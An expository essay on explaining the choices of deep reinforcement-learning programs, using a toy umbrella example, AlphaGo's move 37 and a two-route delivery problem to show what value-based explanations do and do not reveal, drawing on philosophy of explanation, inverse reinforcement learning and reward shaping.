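# How a Learned Program Computes Its Choice and Why It Chose It: Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning

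## How a reinforcement-learning program chooses, and what "why" can ask

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated road, and from time to time receives a number that scores how well it is doing. It adjusts itself so that actions that led to good scores become more frequent. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. These programs can perform very well, but their choices can be very hard to explain, because nobody can simply look up the reason for a particular move in the network's numbers. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that studies this problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

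A program's choice is hard to explain partly because "Why did it do that?" can mean several different things, and people easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. The usual answer is that the program chose the action with the highest estimated value. To judge that answer, you need to know what a value is, where it comes from, and whether the program uses values to choose at all.

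### States, rewards and values

At every step the program receives a description of its situation, the *state* $s$, and selects an *action* $a$. It then receives a *reward* $r$, computed by a rule the designers wrote (the *reward function*), and moves to a new state. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* that a program may take many actions before any reward arrives, and the learning method then has to attribute the reward to those earlier actions. The program's *policy*, $\pi$, is its rule for acting. For each state, it gives either one action or a probability for each action.

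Training aims at a large *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A *value function* gives the return to be expected. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

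$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that chance may bring. A learning program does not have these averages, only estimates of them.

Consider a program that picks, every morning, whether its owner carries an umbrella. Carrying it costs a reward of −1 at once, because umbrellas are a nuisance. Walking home in the rain without one brings −10 in the evening. Nothing else earns or costs anything, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If rain follows 40% of dark mornings and 5% of clear ones, the true values are these:

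| Morning | Carry | Leave at home |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | −1 | 0.9 × 0.4 × (−10) = −3.6 |
| Clear | −1 | 0.9 × 0.05 × (−10) = −0.45 |

So the umbrella should go along on dark mornings and stay at home on clear ones. The program has to find this out from experience, and a standard method for doing so, Q-learning, corrects one estimate after each action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

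Here $s'$ is the state that followed, and the bracket is the gap between what has just happened and the old estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ fixes how much of the gap the program closes. Suppose that the program has arrived at exactly the right four numbers, and that $\alpha$ is 0.1. One clear morning it leaves the umbrella at home and, against the odds, it rains. The new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the estimate for leaving moves a tenth of the way from −0.45 to −9, which puts it at −1.305. That is below −1. On the next clear morning the program picks the umbrella, and it will go on picking it, because the rule corrects only the estimate for the action actually taken. (Designers usually make a program try random actions during training, partly to get it out of such ruts.)

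An umbrella under a blue sky is just the sort of action that makes people ask why.

### Three ways of choosing

The umbrella program compares its estimates for the current state and takes the action with the highest one. A deep Q-network does the same, with a neural network in place of the table. For programs of this kind, the value-based answer is literally true: the program took the umbrella because −1 is more than −1.305. But the action with the highest estimate isn't necessarily the best one. Leaving the umbrella at home would still have averaged −0.45, so the program chose the worse action.

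Many other programs learn a policy directly. One part, the *actor*, turns the state into a probability for each action, and the program draws its action at random from these probabilities. Another part, the *critic*, estimates $V$ and is used only in training. A3C, a method from 2016, trains the two together. Suppose the umbrella program has an actor that on dark mornings assigns 80% to carrying the umbrella and 20% to leaving it. An accurate critic then puts the value of a dark morning at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−3.6) = −1.52. One dark morning the program leaves the umbrella, and the evening stays dry. The return is 0, which exceeds the critic's estimate by 1.52. This difference is the *advantage*, and the training rule makes an action with a positive advantage more probable next time. Had it rained, the return would have been −9 and the advantage −7.48, and the rule would have lowered the probability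 of leaving by much more than the dry evening raised it. Over many days the decreases outweigh the increases, and leaving becomes less probable.

The program does not use the critic's estimate to choose an action. An engineer can delete the critic's output after training and the program will act exactly as before. In many designs, though, the actor and the critic share most of one network, so training the critic also affects how the actor computes. On the morning when the program sampled the action of leaving, it took the action with the lower value. "It maximised its value function" is therefore false as a description of both the mechanism and the result.

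Game-playing programs often choose in another way, by searching ahead. They simulate continuations from the current position, using a network to propose which moves to examine and to estimate how good the resulting positions are. An umbrella program built this way would need a model of the weather and would simulate a number of days before each choice. The value-based answer describes only part of how such a program chooses, because the choice also depends on the network's proposals and the course of the search. The program may finally choose the move it examined most often during the search.

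The usual reply, then, literally describes only how the Q-network chooses. Even there, someone puzzled by the umbrella choice learns little from hearing that −1 is higher than −1.305. A value is an average over possible futures, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they are also given a cause for them.

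### How the action came about, and what it was for

A *how-explanation* is an account of the computation that turned the input into the action. For the umbrella program it is short and complete: the program found the two entries for a clear morning, compared them, and output the action with the larger one. We can test this explanation with an *intervention*. If we change the entry −1.305 to −0.9, the program leaves the umbrella at home. Miller ties how-questions to this kind of reasoning, since answering them means working out which causes one would have to remove to prevent the event. A how-explanation is far harder to get for a large network, but it is still an account of the computation that produced the action.

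A *why-explanation* identifies what the action was for, what favoured it over an alternative, or what in training made the program act that way. Someone who has the whole how-explanation in the umbrella example may still want any of these. Miller makes the related point that when researchers in the field extract and display a chain of causes, they are doing causal attribution, and the person looking at the display may still have no explanation.

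The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and chemistry, and for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because somebody wanted them to roll. The obvious answer to what the umbrella was for is to keep the owner dry, and the designers certainly had this in mind when they set the penalty for rain. But nothing in the table stands for rain or for being dry. When the program chooses, it has only four numbers, and the reward function that gave them their meaning is no longer involved.

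A human neighbour might carry an umbrella under the same blue sky because she has read the forecast or because she is returning it to a friend. Either reason would make sense of what she does, but only one need be her *operative reason*, the one that actually produced the action. The question of what makes one reason rather than another the operative one is associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson. Rain that evening would show that taking the umbrella was a good idea, but not why she took it. Miller makes the same distinction for programs, saying that a justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good but need not describe how the person or program reached it.

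Dazeley and colleagues are more hopeful about explaining choices by their purpose. They distinguish explanations of a program's immediate reaction to its input from explanations by its current goal, and they consider reinforcement learning well suited to explanations by goal because the reward signal represents the objective. That is a reasonable starting point, but the reward function is part of the program's training. Inferring the finished program's goal from it is a further step, which the example of the blue-sky umbrella already makes look doubtful. It is also unsettled whether a goal is something in the program or, as in Dennett's "intentional stance", something observers ascribe to the program because doing so helps them predict what it will do.

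### Why this rather than that

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person asking why their barn caught fire. "Because it had oxygen in it" is correct but useless, since other buildings in the area also had oxygen in them and did not burn. The person wants to know why this barn burned when the others did not, and "Because someone threw a lit cigarette into the hay" would answer that.

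The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative that the questioner has in mind the *foil*. He shows in *Making a Difference* that changing the foil can change the explanation of the same event. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. It does not explain why India has a famine when some other drought-stricken country has none, and India's failure to build up food reserves may be a better explanation of that difference. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of the case where Q did not happen.

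The rule is stricter than David Lewis's. Lewis held that we can explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. By this standard, an invitation from Monash University explains why he went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. It would still meet Lewis's standard, though, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

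Most of the researchers Miller surveys hold that every why-question has a foil, stated or not. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that some questions, asked out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, call for the whole chain of causes. But they agree that people tend to ask contrastive questions when they have just seen something unexpected. An odd move by a program is one example of such an unexpected event.

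The umbrella under the blue sky has at least three foils:

- *Rather than leaving it at home.* The estimate for leaving had fallen below −1. This is the value-based answer, and it is correct as far as it goes.
- *Rather than leaving it at home, as on the clear morning last week.* A wet evening came in between. The Difference Condition fits perfectly here, because the wet evening belongs to the history of today's choice and not to that of last week's.
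- *Rather than taking a raincoat.* The designers gave the program no such action. Miller has a similar case, an imaginary program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders; it never answers "octopus", because octopus is not among its categories.

Lipton admits that his model works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two barns or two mornings. A single choice between carrying the umbrella and leaving it provides only one. He remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur, which nobody can do. With a program, one very nearly can, by restoring the same state, changing one thing and running it again. Some difficulty remains, because many different changes would have made the program leave the umbrella at home (a different sky, a different entry in the table, a different rule for comparing entries), and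 there is no single answer to what would have been different earlier had the outcome been different. Knowing the foil at least narrows down which changes are worth trying.

When a program draws its actions at random, we can explain the probability of an action but not the result of a particular draw. Suppose the actor gives leaving the umbrella at home a probability of 20%, and the draw selects that action. Only the draw distinguishes that morning from an identical one on which the program took the umbrella. Rachum and colleagues describe a music recommender that answers a tenth of all requests with *The Final Countdown*, where the rate needs explaining rather than any single playing of the song. They argue that a good part of what people want to know about learned programs concerns such patterns over many episodes.

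### How the program came to act so

For the umbrella, the answer most people would find satisfying is the one about the wet evening, which concerns the program's past. Biologists have long separated questions about the past from questions about mechanism. In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished *proximate* causes, which are immediate factors such as physiology, from *ultimate* causes, by which he meant evolutionary explanations such as natural selection. In recollections recorded for Web of Stories, he gave the example of migration. A bird leaves when the temperature drops or the light reaches a certain level, and it responds to those signals because its genetic programme makes it do so. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) examines how well the distinction has held up, and summarises Mayr's view as being that the two kinds of cause answer different questions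 and do not compete.

Mayr thought that only living things have both proximate and ultimate causes, and that inanimate matter has a single set. A trained program doesn't fit this division well, because it is inanimate but has many "causes that have a history", a phrase of Mayr's quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*. The proximate causes of the program's choice to carry an umbrella under a blue sky are the clear sky, two entries in a table and a comparison. The ultimate causes are the wet evening, a reward function that makes a soaking ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, and a learning rate of 0.1. Each of these mattered. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the same wet evening would have moved the estimate only to about −0.54, and the program would have left the umbrella at home.

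In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about any behaviour: what causes it, what survival value it has, how it evolved, and how it develops in the individual. Verhulst and Bolhuis (2010) trace the first three to Julian Huxley and credit Tinbergen with adding the last. For a program, causation is the how-question, development is the training run, and evolution might be the series of earlier versions that the designers kept or discarded. The parallel is loose, since training partly resembles both natural selection and individual learning. The question about survival value is useful because it differs from "what for?". Under a clear sky, the program loses 1 in reward each time it takes the umbrella, but would lose only 0.45 on average by leaving it. Because the habit lowers the program's reward, "it does this because doing this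 earns reward" is a wrong explanation of it, even though reward shaped the program.

David Marr, who studied vision, sorted descriptions of a system into three levels: the *computational* level (what the system computes, and to what end), the *representational* level (how it encodes information and by what procedure it gets from input to output), and the *hardware* that carries out the procedure. How-questions belong mainly to the representational level, and "what for?" to the computational one. A contrastive question can belong to either, depending on the foil. "How did it come to act so?" fits none of the three, because they all describe the finished system rather than its past. In the umbrella program, the representational level is a table that anyone can read. In a deep network, it is the level engineers don't start out knowing. They know the hardware, can print every number in the network,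 and wrote down the training objective, but they have to discover the procedure that gets from input to output.

Research has covered these questions unevenly. Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the papers by what each was meant to explain. They counted 192 papers on a program's policy as a whole, 105 on single actions, 17 on how learning produced the policy, and three on what the program is optimising or what its goals are.

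## AlphaGo's move 37

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four of them. Its most famous move came early in the second game, on 10 March. On move 37, AlphaGo, playing Black, put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, and players normally use it against stones on the third line, because pressing an opponent along the fourth line gives that opponent a lot of territory.

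In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* (transcript on Coconote), one professional thought the move was a mistake. Another called it simply bad and added, "We don't know why." Lee had left the room to smoke. When he returned, he spent more than 12 minutes on his reply, where one or two would have been normal, and he resigned some hours later. Move 37 may not have won the game, however. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk attributed the defeat to mistakes Lee made in overtime.

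David Silver, the lead researcher, said in MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) that the move surprised DeepMind's own team too, and he called it an example of creativity. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis still called it "creative" ten years after the move, in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). In the film, Silver recalls having "a poke around in AlphaGo" and finding a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a human would have played the move. Neither the probability nor the description of the move as creative explains why AlphaGo chose it.

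### What the one in ten thousand measures

People often misquote the figure. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) presents it as a proportion of players, and the website *Move 37* describes it as AlphaGo's prediction of its own move. Google's blog post after the match more carefully described it as the move's chance "of being played by a human".

That wording fits one part of the program, the *policy network*. Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described it in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (*Nature*, January 2016). They trained it to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. It gives every legal move a probability, and in positions not used in training, the move it rated most probable matched the player's 57% of the time.

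So the figure is almost certainly this network's estimate of how likely a human was to choose that point in that position. It is not a frequency counted from game records, since the exact position had very probably never arisen before. Nor is it Black's chance of winning or the chance that AlphaGo would play there. The estimate is also rough, because a network can be good at identifying likely moves and still be unable to tell a 1-in-10,000 move from a 1-in-2,000 move.

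### How the search settles on a move

The *Nature* paper describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee had larger networks and a differently trained value network, but DeepMind later described the two as similar in most respects. The policy network only proposes moves, and a search then chooses among them. Google DeepMind simplifies this in a short account on its website, writing that the policy network "selects the next move to play".

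The search consists of a great many simulations, each of which starts from the position on the board and follows a sequence of moves. At every position $s$ along the way, the program picks the move $a$ for which this sum is largest:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{N(s)}\;\frac{P(s,a)}{N(s,a)+1}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that went through the move, and $Q(s,a)$ is the running average of the evaluations they produced. $N(s)$ is the sum of these visit counts over all the moves available in the position. Unlike the umbrella program's learned table, this $Q$ is computed during the game. $P(s,a)$, the *prior*, comes from the policy network. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves a human would be likely to play and shrinks as more simulations go through the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts.

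When a simulation reaches the edge of what the program has explored, the program evaluates the position there in two ways. A second network, the *value network*, estimates the outcome directly. The program also runs a *rollout*, in which a fast but fairly crude move-picker plays both sides to the end of the game, and the program scores the result by the rules. It averages the two evaluations and uses the average to update $Q$ and $N$ for every move along the path. When the search time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues preferred this to playing the move with the highest average because a few outliers can distort an average more easily than a visit count.

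The most visited move usually has the highest average as well, but not always. Here is an invented position with three candidate moves after 400 simulations, with $c$ set to 1 and values given as chances of winning:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | 280 | 0.52 | 0.043 | 0.563 |
| Odd | 0.05 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.012 | 0.562 |
| Passive | 0.35 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.171 | 0.551 |

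If the search stops here, AlphaGo plays the familiar move even though the odd one has the higher average, so it would be false to say that it chose the move with the highest estimated value. It plays the familiar move because human players like it, and their preference gave the move an initial advantage that 400 simulations did not overcome. If the averages stayed the same, the odd move would take the lead in visits after about 1,500 simulations.

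The human prior worked against move 37. If the odd move's prior were 0.0001 instead of 0.05, and a move without any visits counted as even, at 0.5, the search would first try the odd move after some 50,000 simulations instead of within the first 20. AlphaGo rescaled the network's probabilities before using them, so the real delay may have been quite different. A low prior therefore delays a move without ruling it out, but once the move has been tried, the bonus does almost nothing to bring the search back to it. A move with a smaller prior and more visits than its rivals always has a smaller bonus, so if the search kept returning to it, its average value must have been higher than theirs. The value-based answer is therefore closer to the truth for move 37 than for many of AlphaGo's ordinary moves.

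*How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable* (Park, 2022) discusses a real case of the same kind, from a game against Fan Hui reported in the *Nature* paper. The policy network gave one move a probability of 60% and another, an invasion of the corner, 35%. The value network gave a very low rating to the move that humans would prefer and its highest rating, 54%, to the invasion, which AlphaGo played.

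### Is AlphaGo a maximiser?

In the film, a member of the team tells the commentators that AlphaGo tries to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, and that a slow-looking move may be a sign that it is well ahead. This explains a class of puzzling moves. In training, a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty, so a program that is ahead loses nothing by giving up points for safety. The foil is a program trained to win by as much as possible, which would have taken the points.

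One way to ask whether winning is a goal that AlphaGo has when it chooses, or only something that shaped it in training, is to imagine changing the goal after training. The umbrella program would not respond, because it no longer uses its reward function. AlphaGo would respond in part. Suppose someone reversed the rules, so that the player who controls *less* of the board wins. The rollouts apply the rules at the end of each simulated game, so half of every evaluation would change at once. The value network would still rate positions by the old rules, and the policy network would still propose moves that humans play when they want more territory. So AlphaGo computes who wins in its rollouts when it chooses, but winning affects the two networks only through their training.

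Lee's one victory suggests that the difference matters in practice. He was behind in game four when he played a brilliant 78th move, to which Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance. AlphaGo blundered on its next turn and lost. The priors guide the search through the opponent's replies as well as AlphaGo's own moves, so a reply that humans hardly ever play gets few simulations. A true maximiser would have weighed Lee's move by the damage it could do. The small number of simulations is a likely explanation of the blunder, though the 1 in 10,000 figure alone doesn't prove it.

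Imitating humans helps AlphaGo win. When Silver and colleagues replaced its policy network with a much simpler move predictor, it played far worse. They also found that the network trained on human games served the search better than a stronger one that had improved by playing against itself, and guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Because search time is limited, choosing which moves to examine matters as much as evaluating them. AlphaGo as a whole roughly maximises its chance of winning, but its parts learned other tasks, and the explanation of a particular move may lie in any of them.

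### What the stone was for

*What was so great about Move 37*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by someone whose views on AI were influenced a good deal by the move and who realised they should find out what was good about it. Suppose this person could see the whole search: every visit count, every average, and the main line, which is the sequence of moves the program rated most likely to follow. What else would they need to understand why the move was good?

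The main line shows what AlphaGo expected to happen, but only for part of the game. According to a member of the team in the film, the search looked at most 50 or 60 moves ahead. From move 37 that reaches roughly move 95, when much of the game is still to come, and the reason for preferring the position at the end of the line is again a number. The Go researchers Attila Egri-Nagy and Antti Törmänen, whom Park quotes, point out that an all-knowing network would give only winning chances of 0%, 50% or 100%. The rules of the Seoul match gave White 7.5 points for moving second, which made a draw impossible, leaving only 0% and 100%. A figure such as 55% therefore describes the network's uncertainty, not a feature of the position. Even an exact value reveals little about the reasons for a move, as a later example will show.

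A Go player wants to know what the move accomplishes. In the film, Fan Hui, who was in the room, says it made all the stones that Black had already played work together, like a network with links everywhere. This explanation gives a purpose and a plan that a player can use in other games. But AlphaGo's search tree has no entry for stones working together. The value network evaluates the whole board and may well respond to such relations, but it may have rated the move highly for some other reason. In that case, Fan's explanation justifies the move but doesn't give the reason AlphaGo chose it.

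An intervention could help decide between the two. One would remove one of the black stones that move 37 is supposed to link up, run the search again, and compare the average for move 37 with the average for the foil, the move a professional would have expected. If the advantage of move 37 disappears, Fan's account gains support. If it stays the same, the link to that stone was not what mattered. The one-in-ten-thousand figure helps least with this comparison, because it shows that humans would have played something else but not what was wrong with that move.

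This may ask for too much. Professionals also defend their moves by reading out lines ("if White goes there, Black cuts here"), and most people would accept these as reasons. AlphaGo's lines have an advantage over Fan's commentary, because the visit counts along them produced the move. The professionals also couldn't say what was wrong with a shoulder hit on the fifth line; they just knew that one doesn't play it. AlphaGo's numbers can be informative even without commentary. Hassabis told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high from about halfway through game two, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

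Players have learned from this kind of output. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early corner invasion that textbooks had long advised against because it gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, which gave the opponent less influence. At least one professional soon tried the invasion in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's new sequences.

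Evidence from later programs also supports the idea that move 37 was good because of something in the position. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a program that learned by playing against itself, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might not have played it, because training involves so much chance. Both can be true, since chance in training can explain why this particular copy of AlphaGo found the move, while something about the position explains why a quite different program found it too. KataGo's agreement doesn't identify what in the position makes the move good.

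Human experts helped explain AlphaGo's lessons to players. In one game AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which normally gains very little. Baker and Fan say that AlphaGo judged it worthwhile to keep White's stones separated. The idea of separation is theirs, and it makes the example teachable. *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), one of the commentaries that DeepMind published on the match, likewise sets AlphaGo's winning chances and preferred lines beside reasons that human experts supplied. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a program's line helps a person most when the person could have had the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence. More often, they say, the program chooses by a judgement of the whole board that is hard to put into human terms. Move 37 looks like one of these choices.

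Park asks whether Go programs have become less explainable as they have become stronger. Park compares the policy network to *abduction*, the generation of hypotheses, and the value network to *inference to the best explanation*, which evaluates them. While the two networks were separate, a person could in principle follow how they divided the work. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned without human games, uses a single network for both tasks. Park imagines a reader accusing DeepMind of making its program obscure on purpose, and replies that one network can still perform both functions. Park sees some truth in the accusation, though, because merging the networks made the program much stronger but slightly worse at predicting moves. Park suggests that people who want explainable programs should consider separating the networks again.

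The comparison captures the difference between proposing and testing, but it does little to explain move 37. A move in Go isn't a hypothesis about anything, so a program that selects the best one hasn't necessarily found an explanation it could pass on. Park's argument also depends on the merger having changed more than it did. AlphaGo Zero's network still gives probabilities and a value as separate outputs, and its search still combines them. I think the greater loss is in what the probabilities mean. AlphaGo Zero learned them from its own searches, so they no longer estimate what a human would play, and nobody could use them to find where the program and human players would choose differently.

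An older proposal by Park, to treat each move as an argument with unstated premises, seems more useful here. For move 37, the lines and percentages are the stated premises, and the unstated ones are whatever makes the resulting positions good for Black. The value network may contain these in a form that people could learn, as researchers later found for some chess concepts in AlphaZero. Or the network's estimate may add up thousands of small features of the board, none of which matters much alone. A complete list of the premises would then exist, but it would be of little use to someone deciding where to put the next stone.

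## A two-step decision problem whose value function is fully known

In a small enough problem, anyone can work out every value exactly. If those values still explain little about a choice, inaccuracy can't be the reason, as it might be for AlphaGo's estimates and move 37. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) used such a problem, a short chain of decisions in which two different routes each earn a total reward of 2. They asked whether a finished program's values are enough to work out the *intended outcome* of an action, meaning what the program's action is meant to bring about.

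### Two roads worth the same

Here is a version of the problem with a story added. A program drives a delivery van. At the depot it can set out, which earns 1 and takes the van to a fork in the road, or stay, which earns nothing and ends the day. At the fork it can take the bridge or the tunnel. Either road earns another 1, and then the day ends. Nothing depends on chance, and future rewards count in full ($\gamma = 1$). These are the true values, assuming that the program chooses as well as possible afterwards:

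| Place | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Set out | 2 |
| Depot | Stay | 0 |
| Fork | Bridge | 1 |
| Fork | Tunnel | 1 |

If someone asks why the van sets out on Monday morning, a correct answer based on values is that setting out is worth 2 and staying is worth 0. But this answer doesn't show whether the van is heading for the bridge or the tunnel.

Two programs can both pick the action with the highest value but break ties differently, one by taking the bridge and the other by taking the tunnel. Both are optimal, and both have exactly the table above. The future that follows from setting out is "fork, then bridge" for the first and "fork, then tunnel" for the second. A method that reads only the table gets the same input from both programs, so it must give the same answer about this future for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

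This is the whole proof of Yau and colleagues' Theorem 1, which states that when a problem has several optimal policies, one cannot in general recover the program's intended outcome from the values. The proof works because a problem can have many optimal policies but only one optimal $Q$, a general fact that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) mention in passing in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Yau and colleagues conclude that the missing information has to be collected while the program is learning.

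Words like "intends" and "expects" have a weaker meaning here than usual. The future a program expects is the one its own rule for choosing would lead to in the world it was trained in. The van's table contains no representation of a bridge.

### How far the theorem reaches

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), one reviewer correctly objected that the proof gives a single counterexample, which shows that recovering the outcome sometimes fails, not that it always does. If the bridge earned 1.1 instead of 1, anyone with the table and a road map could predict the van's route. But the reviewer added that even one counterexample casts doubt on the usefulness of explanations worked out after training.

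Ties are also fairly common in simple problems. In one test by Yau and colleagues, a taxi picks up and drops off a passenger on a grid where two routes are often equally short, and their results included such a tie. Exact ties are rare in a deep network, because its estimates for two equally good roads might be 1.003 and 0.998. The value-based answer would then be right about which road was chosen, but the difference in value it is based on would be an accident of training.

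The theorem concerns only the values. Someone with access to the van's code could look up how it breaks ties. An actor-critic program would store its choice at the fork directly, so its actor might give the bridge a probability of 100% while its critic valued the fork at 1 whichever road came next. A deep network can also hold information about its future actions that never appears in its output values, as researchers later found in a program that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. So it may still be possible to explain a trained network by its expected future, but the theorem shows that the output values may not contain the information needed.

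A value discards information even when there are no ties. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a value of 8.1 could mean a reward of 10 two steps from now, a reward of 9 on the next step, or an immediate gamble with an 81% chance of winning 10. These are different reasons for acting. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism, that a single number does not show which rewards a program can expect or when.

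### The same answer for every action

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) write in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that learned programs know at most that one action is preferable to another or has a higher value, "but not why that is so or how it came to be".

For a program that always takes the action with the highest value, "it had the highest value" is true of every action it ever takes. Someone who already knows how the program chooses therefore learns nothing about this particular choice. Suppose that the van's program was trained on real traffic, that the bridge came out ahead, and that an engineer thinks two explanations equally likely: the bridge is quicker, or the tunnel flooded on many training days. The bridge would have had the highest value in either case. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first explanation after hearing the value-based answer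 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.5,$$

which is what it was before. A training log with 30 floods in 100 days would have moved it a good deal.

The answer identifies reward as the program's aim, but this explains little, because observers can describe any behaviour as maximising some reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies its key difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The simplest of these functions gives zero reward for everything. Under that function, setting out, staying, taking the bridge, taking the tunnel and even driving into the river all have a value of 0, so they all have the highest value.

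Requiring a reward function under which the observed policy is the *only* optimal one excludes the zero function, but functions arbitrarily close to zero still pass, as Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's paper. Any policy that prescribes one action per state can also meet this requirement, whatever those actions are. The reward function only has to give 1 when the program follows the policy and 0 when it does anything else. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, following the policy forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, while deviating once and then following it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the policy is uniquely optimal.

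Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. This picks one candidate but doesn't show that it is the right one. Skalse and colleagues prove that some of the ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. They also point out that it is often harmless, because someone who only wants to train a good program can use any candidate that leads to the same behaviour. The ambiguity matters more for an explanation, because two reward functions that lead to the same action may imply different purposes for it.

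Even when everyone agrees on the behaviour, the values themselves are partly a matter of bookkeeping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *reward shaping*, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a program during training. Suppose that the designers assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

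$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The optimal policies then stay the same whatever potentials the designers choose, because the additions along a route largely cancel out. Each state's potential is added when the program arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential is left over. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* give the result as $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change.

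This is what shaping does to the van. The first column has the original values, and the other two have potentials added, with the potential at the end of the day always 0:

| Action | No shaping | Depot 5, fork 3 | Depot 2, fork 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out | 2 | −3 | 0 |
| Stay | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Bridge | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In the last column the potentials equal the best achievable values, so every optimal action earns 0. Setting out now earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, either road earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the only nonzero reward is a penalty of 2 for staying. The first and last reward functions have the same optimal policies, but someone reading the first would say that the van sets out to earn 2, while someone reading the last would say that it does so to avoid a penalty. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,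 add that such shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies.

### In defence of the value-based answer

These arguments show that the value-based answer often doesn't explain what an action was for. It can still answer a different question well. As Rachum and colleagues stress, the cause worth citing depends on the foil. For some foils, that cause is the value.

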